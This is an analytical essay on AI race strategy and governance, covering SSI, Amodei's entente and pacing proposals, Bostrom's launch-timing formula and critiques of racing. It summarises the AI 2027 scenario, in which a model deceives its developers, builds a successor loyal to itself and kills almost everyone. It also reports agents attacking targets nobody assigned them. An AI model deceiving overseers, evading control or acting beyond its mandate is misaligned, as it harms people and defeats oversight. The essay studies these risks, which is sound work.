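Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, tried to avoid commercial competition altogether. He left OpenAI that year and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Its original plan, from June 2024, was a "straight shot" to safe superintelligence, without selling weaker products on the way. The company had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

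In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that the market draws companies into a "rat race" full of difficult trade-offs, and that SSI could stay out of it and emerge only when it was ready. He thought SSI could afford this because its rivals spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their research on product features. Patel pointed out that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had ever raised.

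When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said superintelligence might take longer than he had hoped, and he now thought it important for people to see powerful AI before it becomes overwhelming. He said even AI researchers find it hard to imagine what they are building. Patel added that engineers made aircraft and Linux safer mostly by using them and fixing the failures they found. Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence gradually. That brings him much closer to OpenAI's 2023 position, though the first system SSI released might still be far more capable than anything the public had seen.

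He doesn't expect SSI to win, either. He thinks several companies will probably create superintelligences at about the same time, and he describes SSI as an attempt to be "a voice and a participant". He said things could go well for quite some time if the first few such systems all cared about sentient life, but that depends on SSI's rivals as much as on SSI. His only suggestion for the long run was that people become partly AI through brain implants, a solution he said he didn't like.

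### Who would hold the power

Altman made the argument about power in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, which Ma (2024) summarised in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies will lead in AI or authoritarian governments will use it to expand their power, and that "there is no third option". He proposed a US-led coalition that would protect its lead with better security, build many more data centres and power plants, control exports and investment, and set international norms.

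At best, this would produce a better leader, and the coalition would have to keep defending its lead against governments that, by Altman's account, will spend enormous sums to overtake it. Loss of control is a third possibility. Altman himself warned in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm.

Amodei went further that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that Tegmark (2024) quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, he proposed what he called an entente, a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking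 the same bargain. With luck the result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and to Francis Fukuyama's hope that liberal democracy had won for good.

The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's deal, except that a coalition grows country by country instead of making a single offer to a beaten rival. Of the companies' proposals, it comes closest to promising an end to the danger, but it would end only the rivalry between states. Amodei says much less than Aschenbrenner about enforcement, and even a world of contented democracies could lose control of an AI system or let someone build a dangerous one.

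By 2026 his hopes were more modest. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that a coalition with the best AI could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Containment leaves the rival in place, so someone has to keep it up. He expects chip controls to hold China back for only a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. The democracies can use those years to develop AI more carefully, but he has no plan for what happens afterward. He thinks the leader might pull away for good, since each generation of AI can help build the next, but he gives this as a reason to keep an autocracy from getting there first, not as a plan for ending the danger.

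In the same essay, Amodei lists the actors that might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second. He also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. These companies own large data centres, understand the models best and can influence millions of users every day. He therefore wants governments to watch the companies closely and the law to restrain the governments. This implies that even a careful company, such as the well-known one he runs, can't simply be trusted.

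Altman's recent answer is to spread the power out. He wrote in 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. His principles contrast a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold the power themselves. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* notes that he means wide access to AI, not a variety of competing providers. Access gives people little power, since the company can withdraw it and still decides what to build next.

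In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei treats pushing forward as the only option and might launch superintelligence without asking anyone else. He thinks it reasonable to require that a solid majority of the world's population consent first. None of the companies has proposed anything like that, although Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI.

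### Tegmark's reply to the entente

Tegmark answered Amodei within the month. He argued that the entente would start a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish line, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thought this described AGI because developers were closer to building it than to controlling it. In his view, most alignment work trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also argued that if the West raced, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners.

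He noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and merely predict that they won't lose control of theirs. He challenged them to publish a plan for keeping control. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company with a real one would have reason to share it, since even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner could control its AI.

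Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI developers would have to give a numerical safety guarantee before proceeding, much as a nuclear operator must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. Once the United States and China both had such rules, they would have reason to jointly push everyone else to adopt them. So Tegmark also relies on powerful states to stop other people's projects, but neither the United States nor China has to defeat the other first.

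His reply depends on how likely loss of control is. If it is nearly certain, it hardly matters who wins the race. If the risk is 10%, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship could reasonably prefer the entente. One commenter on the essay suggested that Amodei fears lasting authoritarianism more than loss of control, while many people who worry about AI fear loss of control more. In 2026 Amodei still denied that misalignment was inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he called it a real risk and accepted that building carefully was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies.

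Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that AI will remain an obedient tool of states. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that China could dominate the democracies militarily even if it avoided misalignment. The criticism applies better to the entente, which needs AI that is both overpowering and obedient.

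Tegmark's claim that AGI would add little to what tools can offer has become harder to defend. AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Companies now have strong commercial reasons to build general systems that work on their own, so the rules he wants would cost them more than he suggested.

### Whether each careful company adds a competitor

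Fear of an AI monopoly at Google helped motivate OpenAI's founders in 2015. People who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic and SSI. Critics conclude that each attempt to make the race safer has added another company to it. The people involved also brought valuable skills. Anthropic's founding team, for example, had helped discover that AI improves predictably with more computing power, and had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

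The companies' main defence is that others would have made the same advances almost as soon. Google had the money and the researchers. But how fast the others move depends partly on what the careful companies show them. Sutskever told Patel that when one company produces an advance, the rest scramble to match it, and that just learning something is possible is useful. Keeping research secret, as Anthropic and SSI do, slows the spread of methods but can't hide what a released model can do.

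In a later defence, Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If so, bringing those models forward by a few months took little useful time from safety research. But he also wants to slow down now so that the public has time to decide how society should use AI, and the public could have used those earlier months too. He estimates that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, and the arrival of Anthropic and its rivals brought those levels forward by even a year, it did serious harm that better norms and research would have to make up for.

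## The case for moving fast and then slowing down

Some strategists want developers to move fast until they have systems worth studying, then slow down for the most dangerous stretch. Altman's 2023 plan for OpenAI took this approach, but he never said how anyone would know when to slow down. In 2026 Nick Bostrom tried to calculate the timing, and Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period measured in days.

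### Bostrom's condition for going ahead

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it would also lead to deaths.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

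(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general condition also allows for the quality of those years:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The 97% figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and did not improve its quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

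### How long to wait

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. He calls the risk of launching today p₀, and supposes that safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If r stands for −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

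years. The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well, and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

For a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone if its developers launched it today, the formula gives these results:

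| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait under the formula until the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would then lower it by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the gain. The longest waits in the table are at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast safety work is soon finished, while very slow work lowers the risk too little to justify waiting, even when superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

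Bostrom tries several refinements, but none changes the pattern much. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, as does a dislike of gambling with one's life, while a much better life after the launch shortens it. A medical breakthrough could change the pattern more. If people became confident that doctors would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because the risk of dying in that time would be no higher than it is over less than 10 years today. Anyone who accepts his reasoning therefore also has a reason to fund ordinary research on ageing, which would lower the risk of dying while AI is delayed.

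### Studying the real system

The formula assumes that safety work proceeds at a steady rate, which Bostrom doubts. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories about what is coming. Once they have AGI, they can run it in a confined setting, probe how it fails, raise its capabilities slowly and get its help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and finally a long period in which little improves.

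A pause is therefore most useful just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom finds that, for a wide range of starting risks, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios developers should also hurry to reach AGI, because the fast safety progress begins only when they have it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail a given test 30% of the time. Developers could use these tests to identify a very dangerous system, but could hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even such crude tests help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and hold back after failures. Bostrom adds that this works only if whoever is in charge will act on the results.

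The windfall is a reasonable assumption, but it requires that an AGI under study can't mislead the researchers or escape from them, and that its owner delays deployment in the meantime, which the owner may not do. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event but admits that in reality it may be gradual. A company that uses its new AGI internally to develop the next model has already deployed it in the way that matters most for an intelligence explosion, even if no customer has seen it.

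### Why mortality is not a reason to win

In Bostrom's model, waiting is dangerous because people grow old and die, at a rate of 2.5% a year. In the racing argument, it is dangerous because somebody else's AI might cause a catastrophe. The danger in Bostrom's model would be the same if the world had only one AI developer, and his calculation doesn't depend on who launches the system. The model therefore supports launching early but gives no reason to beat a rival. A sick person in Ohio would gain as much from a Chinese superintelligence as from an American one, provided that it was equally safe and its owner equally willing to share the medicine.

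Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, leaving the interests of future generations to later work. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, ordinary deaths don't affect the calculation, because new people replace those who die. Their only reason to hurry is the chance that something else will end humanity first. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4 when the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, and about 17 years when it is 1% a year. Those two extinction chances are invented, but they show the size of the effect. The other dangers would have to reach roughly 2.5% a year before this person was in as much of a hurry as Bostrom's patient. Reckless rivals might be that dangerous, but the case for speed would then depend on them rather than on disease.

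Häggström objects that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. Bostrom acknowledges that old people care about their grandchildren, who have time to wait, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. Häggström replies that he also cares about generations not yet born, a concern the model leaves out. If people were offered a chance of living to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, he expects most would think the question mad. He has no survey to prove this, nor does Bostrom have one showing that people would accept a 20% risk. Häggström also complains, as he does about Amodei, that Bostrom never mentions asking for people's consent.

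Another problem arises from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would pass the simple test if the other four lived for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept. An average can hide who is harmed to produce the gain. It can also hide the harm if a superintelligence extended everyone's life but left them at the mercy of whoever owned it.

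Bostrom writes that his models don't imply any particular policy, but Häggström fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally. He calls the passage in which Bostrom postpones considering future generations a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless advice that people draw from the paper. The fear is reasonable, because the surgery comparison is easy to remember. The comparison is also imperfect, since surgeons ask each patient for consent, while a decision to build superintelligence would be made for everyone at once.

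### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Developers may continue in secret or move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be explosive when it ends. The system for enforcing a worldwide ban could become oppressive, and a short pause could become permanent. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and admits that a failed call for a pause might still do good, for example by bringing more money into safety research.

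The pause Bostrom finds most attractive is one in which the leading developer slows down voluntarily. This needs no regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the developer's lead, which he estimates at a few months. If the United States and China were level, he thinks they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

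### Spending a lead in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has automated most of its research with a model called Agent-4. In the autumn of 2027, its safety researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

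In one ending they decide not to stop because DeepCent is so close behind. They patch the visible problems and let Agent-4 build its successor, which it designs to be loyal to Agent-4. The new system makes itself indispensable to the government and the economy, agrees to a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the other ending, the company restricts Agent-4, gathers proof that the AI has been deceiving people there, and shuts it down. The company goes back to an older, weaker model and brings in outside researchers. Then it builds new systems that have to reason in readable English, which makes them easier to check. Using a lead this way means the company has to work without Agent-4, its best researcher.

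A two-month lead would be too short for this slowdown. In the story, the President uses emergency powers to take most of the computing power of the other American AI companies and give it to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI chips rises from 20% to 50%. The extra chips make up for the lost time. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead was meant to make such a measure unnecessary. The happier ending also leaves the committee in control of a superintelligence, and it assumes that a few months of hard work can solve the safety problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't endorse many of the choices made in it. Because the scenario is fiction, it can't show that a slowdown would succeed, but it does show how much a developer with a short lead would have to give up, based on evidence that a committee could easily explain away.

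### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei asked the real companies to slow down before they faced such a choice. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that unchecked self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems.

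Amodei still rejects the idea of a 2023 pause, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong. Bostrom describes the same windfall, but Amodei thinks it has already begun, before anyone has reached the most dangerous capabilities. If he is right, there is no need to hurry to AGI to get it.

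Pacing, as he defines it, doesn't mean that companies stop training models. They would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts, such as the research group METR, the employee-like access that Anthropic has already promised. They inspect the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents. Without them nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to a slower pace.
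2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the United States should keep its export controls on China while it negotiates. He welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the White House has set up with Beijing. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments also use their talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them.

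Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has no such threat to rely on. The evaluators could still warn the public, which is worth something, but they couldn't stop a training run.

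### Agreement without a slowdown

Amodei published on a Saturday morning, and by that night his counterparts at the other leading companies, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind, had all publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from new data centres, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

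They gave up little by agreeing in public. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would gain from restraint. Investors add to the pressure. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, while Anthropic went ahead with its own.

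In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he complains about. Karpf concludes that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. So far it mostly does regulate itself, and the voluntary White House accord that six AI companies signed covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

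### The antitrust dispute

Even companies that want to slow down together may not be allowed to. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a pact to hold back better models resembles such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support. The industry has asked for an antitrust exemption.

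Critics of the industry oppose giving it an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. The suspicion is plausible, since a loosely written exemption could also let the largest companies shut out smaller ones.

Legislation would avoid much of the problem, because companies would not need to agree on anything if Congress made them all wait for the same length of time. In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general.

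### How much time the speed limit would buy

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei chose this rule because AI companies have used AI in their research for years, for tasks ranging from filtering data to writing code, and a ban on all such use would be hard to define.

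Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to cost the company much.

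Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of Claude take the world to the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. That is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. Gaining one year would take 26 models at 14 days per model, or four at 90 days. The waits would gain less than these figures suggest, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The six-week delay in training probably gains more time.

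Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. Amodei refuses because he thinks stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first, and that AI can be built safely. There are many options between 14 days and stopping altogether. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this admission against him, since it removes one reason for staying in front. By that reasoning, Anthropic could adopt the 60 days now, fall slightly behind OpenAI, and still set an example.

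The most common objection to any slowdown is that it would help China. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back, and he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar defence of existing safety bills, which require large companies to do things like publish the rules their models follow. This defence is convincing for those bills because publishing a document barely delays anyone, but it doesn't apply to a speed limit, whose purpose is delay. The waits that Anthropic has accepted so far are too short to help China much, but they are also too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. If the United States waited that long by itself, it could lose its whole lead, so most of the extra time would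 have to come from an agreement with China.

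## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Under Amodei's plan, the United States would stay in the race but proceed more carefully. Other writers think the country shouldn't race at all, even if it would probably win. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this case in *The Manhattan Trap*, which they first circulated in December 2024, a month after a congressional commission called for a crash programme to reach AGI.

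Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so racers can't dismiss them for underrating the technology. They also grant that states are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They take no position on how soon superintelligence will arrive or how likely people are to lose control of it.

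They also argue that a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The system would have to defeat a nuclear deterrent as well, since the United States could not dictate terms to a country that could still destroy several American cities.

### Three barriers to winning

On these premises, a state has to avoid a war, keep control of what it builds, and then keep its own political system intact.

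The first danger of racing is that it could start a war. Nuclear powers deter one another with weapons that can survive a surprise attack, and an American system able to find or disable those weapons would leave China and Russia unable to deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman think that a government in this position might attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was ready. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would also want to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of how real governments would behave, because its players expect something dramatic to happen.

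If the project survives, its owner has to control a system that can defeat great powers. Critics add that if superintelligence would be decisive, as the racers assume, loss of control is more likely as well as more harmful. To be decisive, the system would have to outclass every rival's AI and army, which suggests extremely fast improvement, probably with AI doing the research. Safety methods that worked on one model might then fail on a far more capable one soon after. A leader could in theory pull away slowly instead, but Katzke and Futerman think rivals would see this coming and steal the technology or attack.

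The last barrier is domestic, because whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over Congress, the courts and the American army as over China. A race meant to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it. This part of the critique needs more than its original premises, since a state survives even if its leaders seize absolute power, and those leaders might welcome the result. The loss counts against racing only for people who value democracy for its own sake, although Aschenbrenner and Amodei do.

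### Steal or strike

The United States faces a dilemma over security if it races. If Chinese spies can steal the project's research and models, China easily keeps up and the United States loses its lead. If they can't, China has no easy way to keep up and more reason to attack.

Aschenbrenner's first step is to lock down the laboratories, but the better that works, the more threatening the project becomes. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few guarded places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. The most dangerous situation may be one in which China can see from construction and electricity use that the United States is close to superintelligence, but can't obtain the model.

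The dilemma is somewhat weaker than it looks, because theft need not wipe out the whole lead. *Against racing to AGI* points out that thieves also need the skill to run and improve what they steal. If spies copied the best American model every six months, China might stay a few months behind, close enough that it saw no need to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

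- **China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean.** In that case China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- **The United States hides how close it is.** Rivals can watch power consumption, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to let the race continue.** The race would then have to be very close, with both sides putting nearly everything into capability, and neither would have any lead to spend on safety.

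The last rejection undermines Aschenbrenner's plan most, because the two-year lead meant to allow time for caution would also convince China that it was losing.

Their answer to the first condition is less convincing. Washington might expect China to recognize the importance of superintelligence only later, and try to build it before then. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely.

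The list also leaves out the possibility that China understands the danger, expects to lose and still doesn't attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. China might also accept a deal of the kind Aschenbrenner proposes. But they think attitudes could change once an intelligence explosion was plainly under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war then at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an adaptation of Katzke and Futerman's paper. So war is far from certain, but even a small chance of nuclear war is a strong reason not to race.

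### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum widen the list of dangers in *Against racing to AGI*. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they describe five:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power from humans.
- People who control an obedient AI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
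- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to well-behaved AI, until humans no longer have any real control.

Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. An obedient system could still start a war or serve a tyrant, though advocates of racing often write as though a developer that has aligned its system can safely enjoy the benefits of winning. Each danger can also return later, since a safe first AGI may have an unsafe successor.

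Several of these dangers need political remedies, and politics is hard to speed up. Bostrom and Amodei argue that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even if this is true, better models won't do much to help a democracy debate and pass a law, or to persuade Beijing and Washington to agree on what happens to the loser of the race. There is some evidence that language models can help people find common ground in political discussions, but a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

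They add that a race could cause an accidental nuclear war well before anyone has superintelligence. Swarms of autonomous weapons might threaten command centres, and AI might make it easier to find hidden submarines. A government that merely believed its rival could do these things might keep its missiles ready to launch at a moment's notice. Faster decisions would also leave leaders less time to use a hotline.

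### Whether the risks add up

If several dangers all depend on the same thing, listing them separately makes a plan look worse than it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their five risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to worry about the others. Katzke and Futerman's three barriers are more closely linked, because each becomes harder to overcome if AI improves suddenly.

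Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each of the three barriers has a 20% chance of defeating the project. If they are independent, the chance of getting past all three is about 51%. Now suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that each barrier has a 35% chance of defeating the project if progress is fast but 5% if it is slow. Each barrier still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of getting past all three rises to about 57%.

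The extra six points don't help racers much, however. Slow progress would make a race safer, but it would also make winning less valuable because, on Katzke and Futerman's account, it wouldn't produce a decisive advantage. The chance that the project gets past every barrier and wins a decisive advantage, which requires fast progress, is about 14%.

Reducing one danger may increase another. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that good news about alignment might raise the chance of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to an owner who wants to seize power.

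### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team compare the international halt that MIRI now favours with three alternatives. In the halt scenario, "Off Switch and Halt", governments build the capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and later use it. The "US National Project" is a race for control of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. Under "Light-Touch", companies keep developing AI with little interference, and under "Threat of Sabotage", rival states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

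Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios for loss of control, catastrophic misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the "lock-in" of a bad state of affairs such as a permanent global dictatorship:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
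| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are only judgements, but if they are right, replacing today's companies with a national project would reduce misuse but make war and dictatorship more likely, and loss of control would be as great a danger as before.

Barnett and Scher also list seven ways a national project could fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists or rogue states, war, hardware or software limits, misalignment, failure to gain a decisive advantage, and bad government. Some of these would waste the effort without destroying anything. The project might run out of computing power, its superintelligence might be unable to stop an enemy's submarines from retaliating, or the measures needed to secure the world might be too invasive for voters to accept. The United States could therefore provoke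 a nuclear rival, take every other risk of the race and still be unable to end the danger.

They prefer a halt mainly because it gives researchers time. They think alignment may take decades of work, and that a rushed project would solve only the easiest problems and might not notice the others. A halt could last as long as necessary, even centuries, while people went on using safe, specialised AI in fields such as medicine.

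Barnett and Scher admit that governments don't yet have the political will to halt, but some of the preparations for an off switch would also serve a national project, including protecting models better and closely tracking who has advanced chips. They think a national project could even make a halt easier, because officials would have fewer developers to stop. That would require the people running the project to recognise that it had become too dangerous, after they had spent vast sums to win.

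The table also makes the halt look better than it should, because it rates a halt that governments have already agreed on and enforced, while its ratings of the national project include the chances of failure. A government choosing today would have to consider that it might try for a halt and fail. Barnett and Scher list the political feasibility of a halt among the main points on which readers may disagree with them. They also warn that central control of the world's computing power could help a dictator, which is why the halt gets only a medium rating for lock-in.

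### The same dangers under worse management

Supporters of racing can reply that if China built superintelligence first, the world would still face the same dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny, but with a dictatorship in charge and perhaps less care over safety.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman that supports racing, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its own survival treats these two outcomes as equally bad, so it accepts the 10% risk and goes ahead.

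The answer may change for someone who cares about humanity as a whole. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then carries a 2% risk of loss of control and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. On those figures, building is better only if Chinese dominance would be at least 44% as bad as loss of control. The physicist Arthur Compton would presumably have held back. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

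If the Chinese project were managed worse and had a 30% chance of losing control, the threshold would fall to about 29%. At a 50% chance of losing control, the United States should build even if it hardly minded Chinese dominance. Someone who favors racing and is confident that China would be reckless therefore has a serious argument, and appealing to humanity's interests doesn't refute it.

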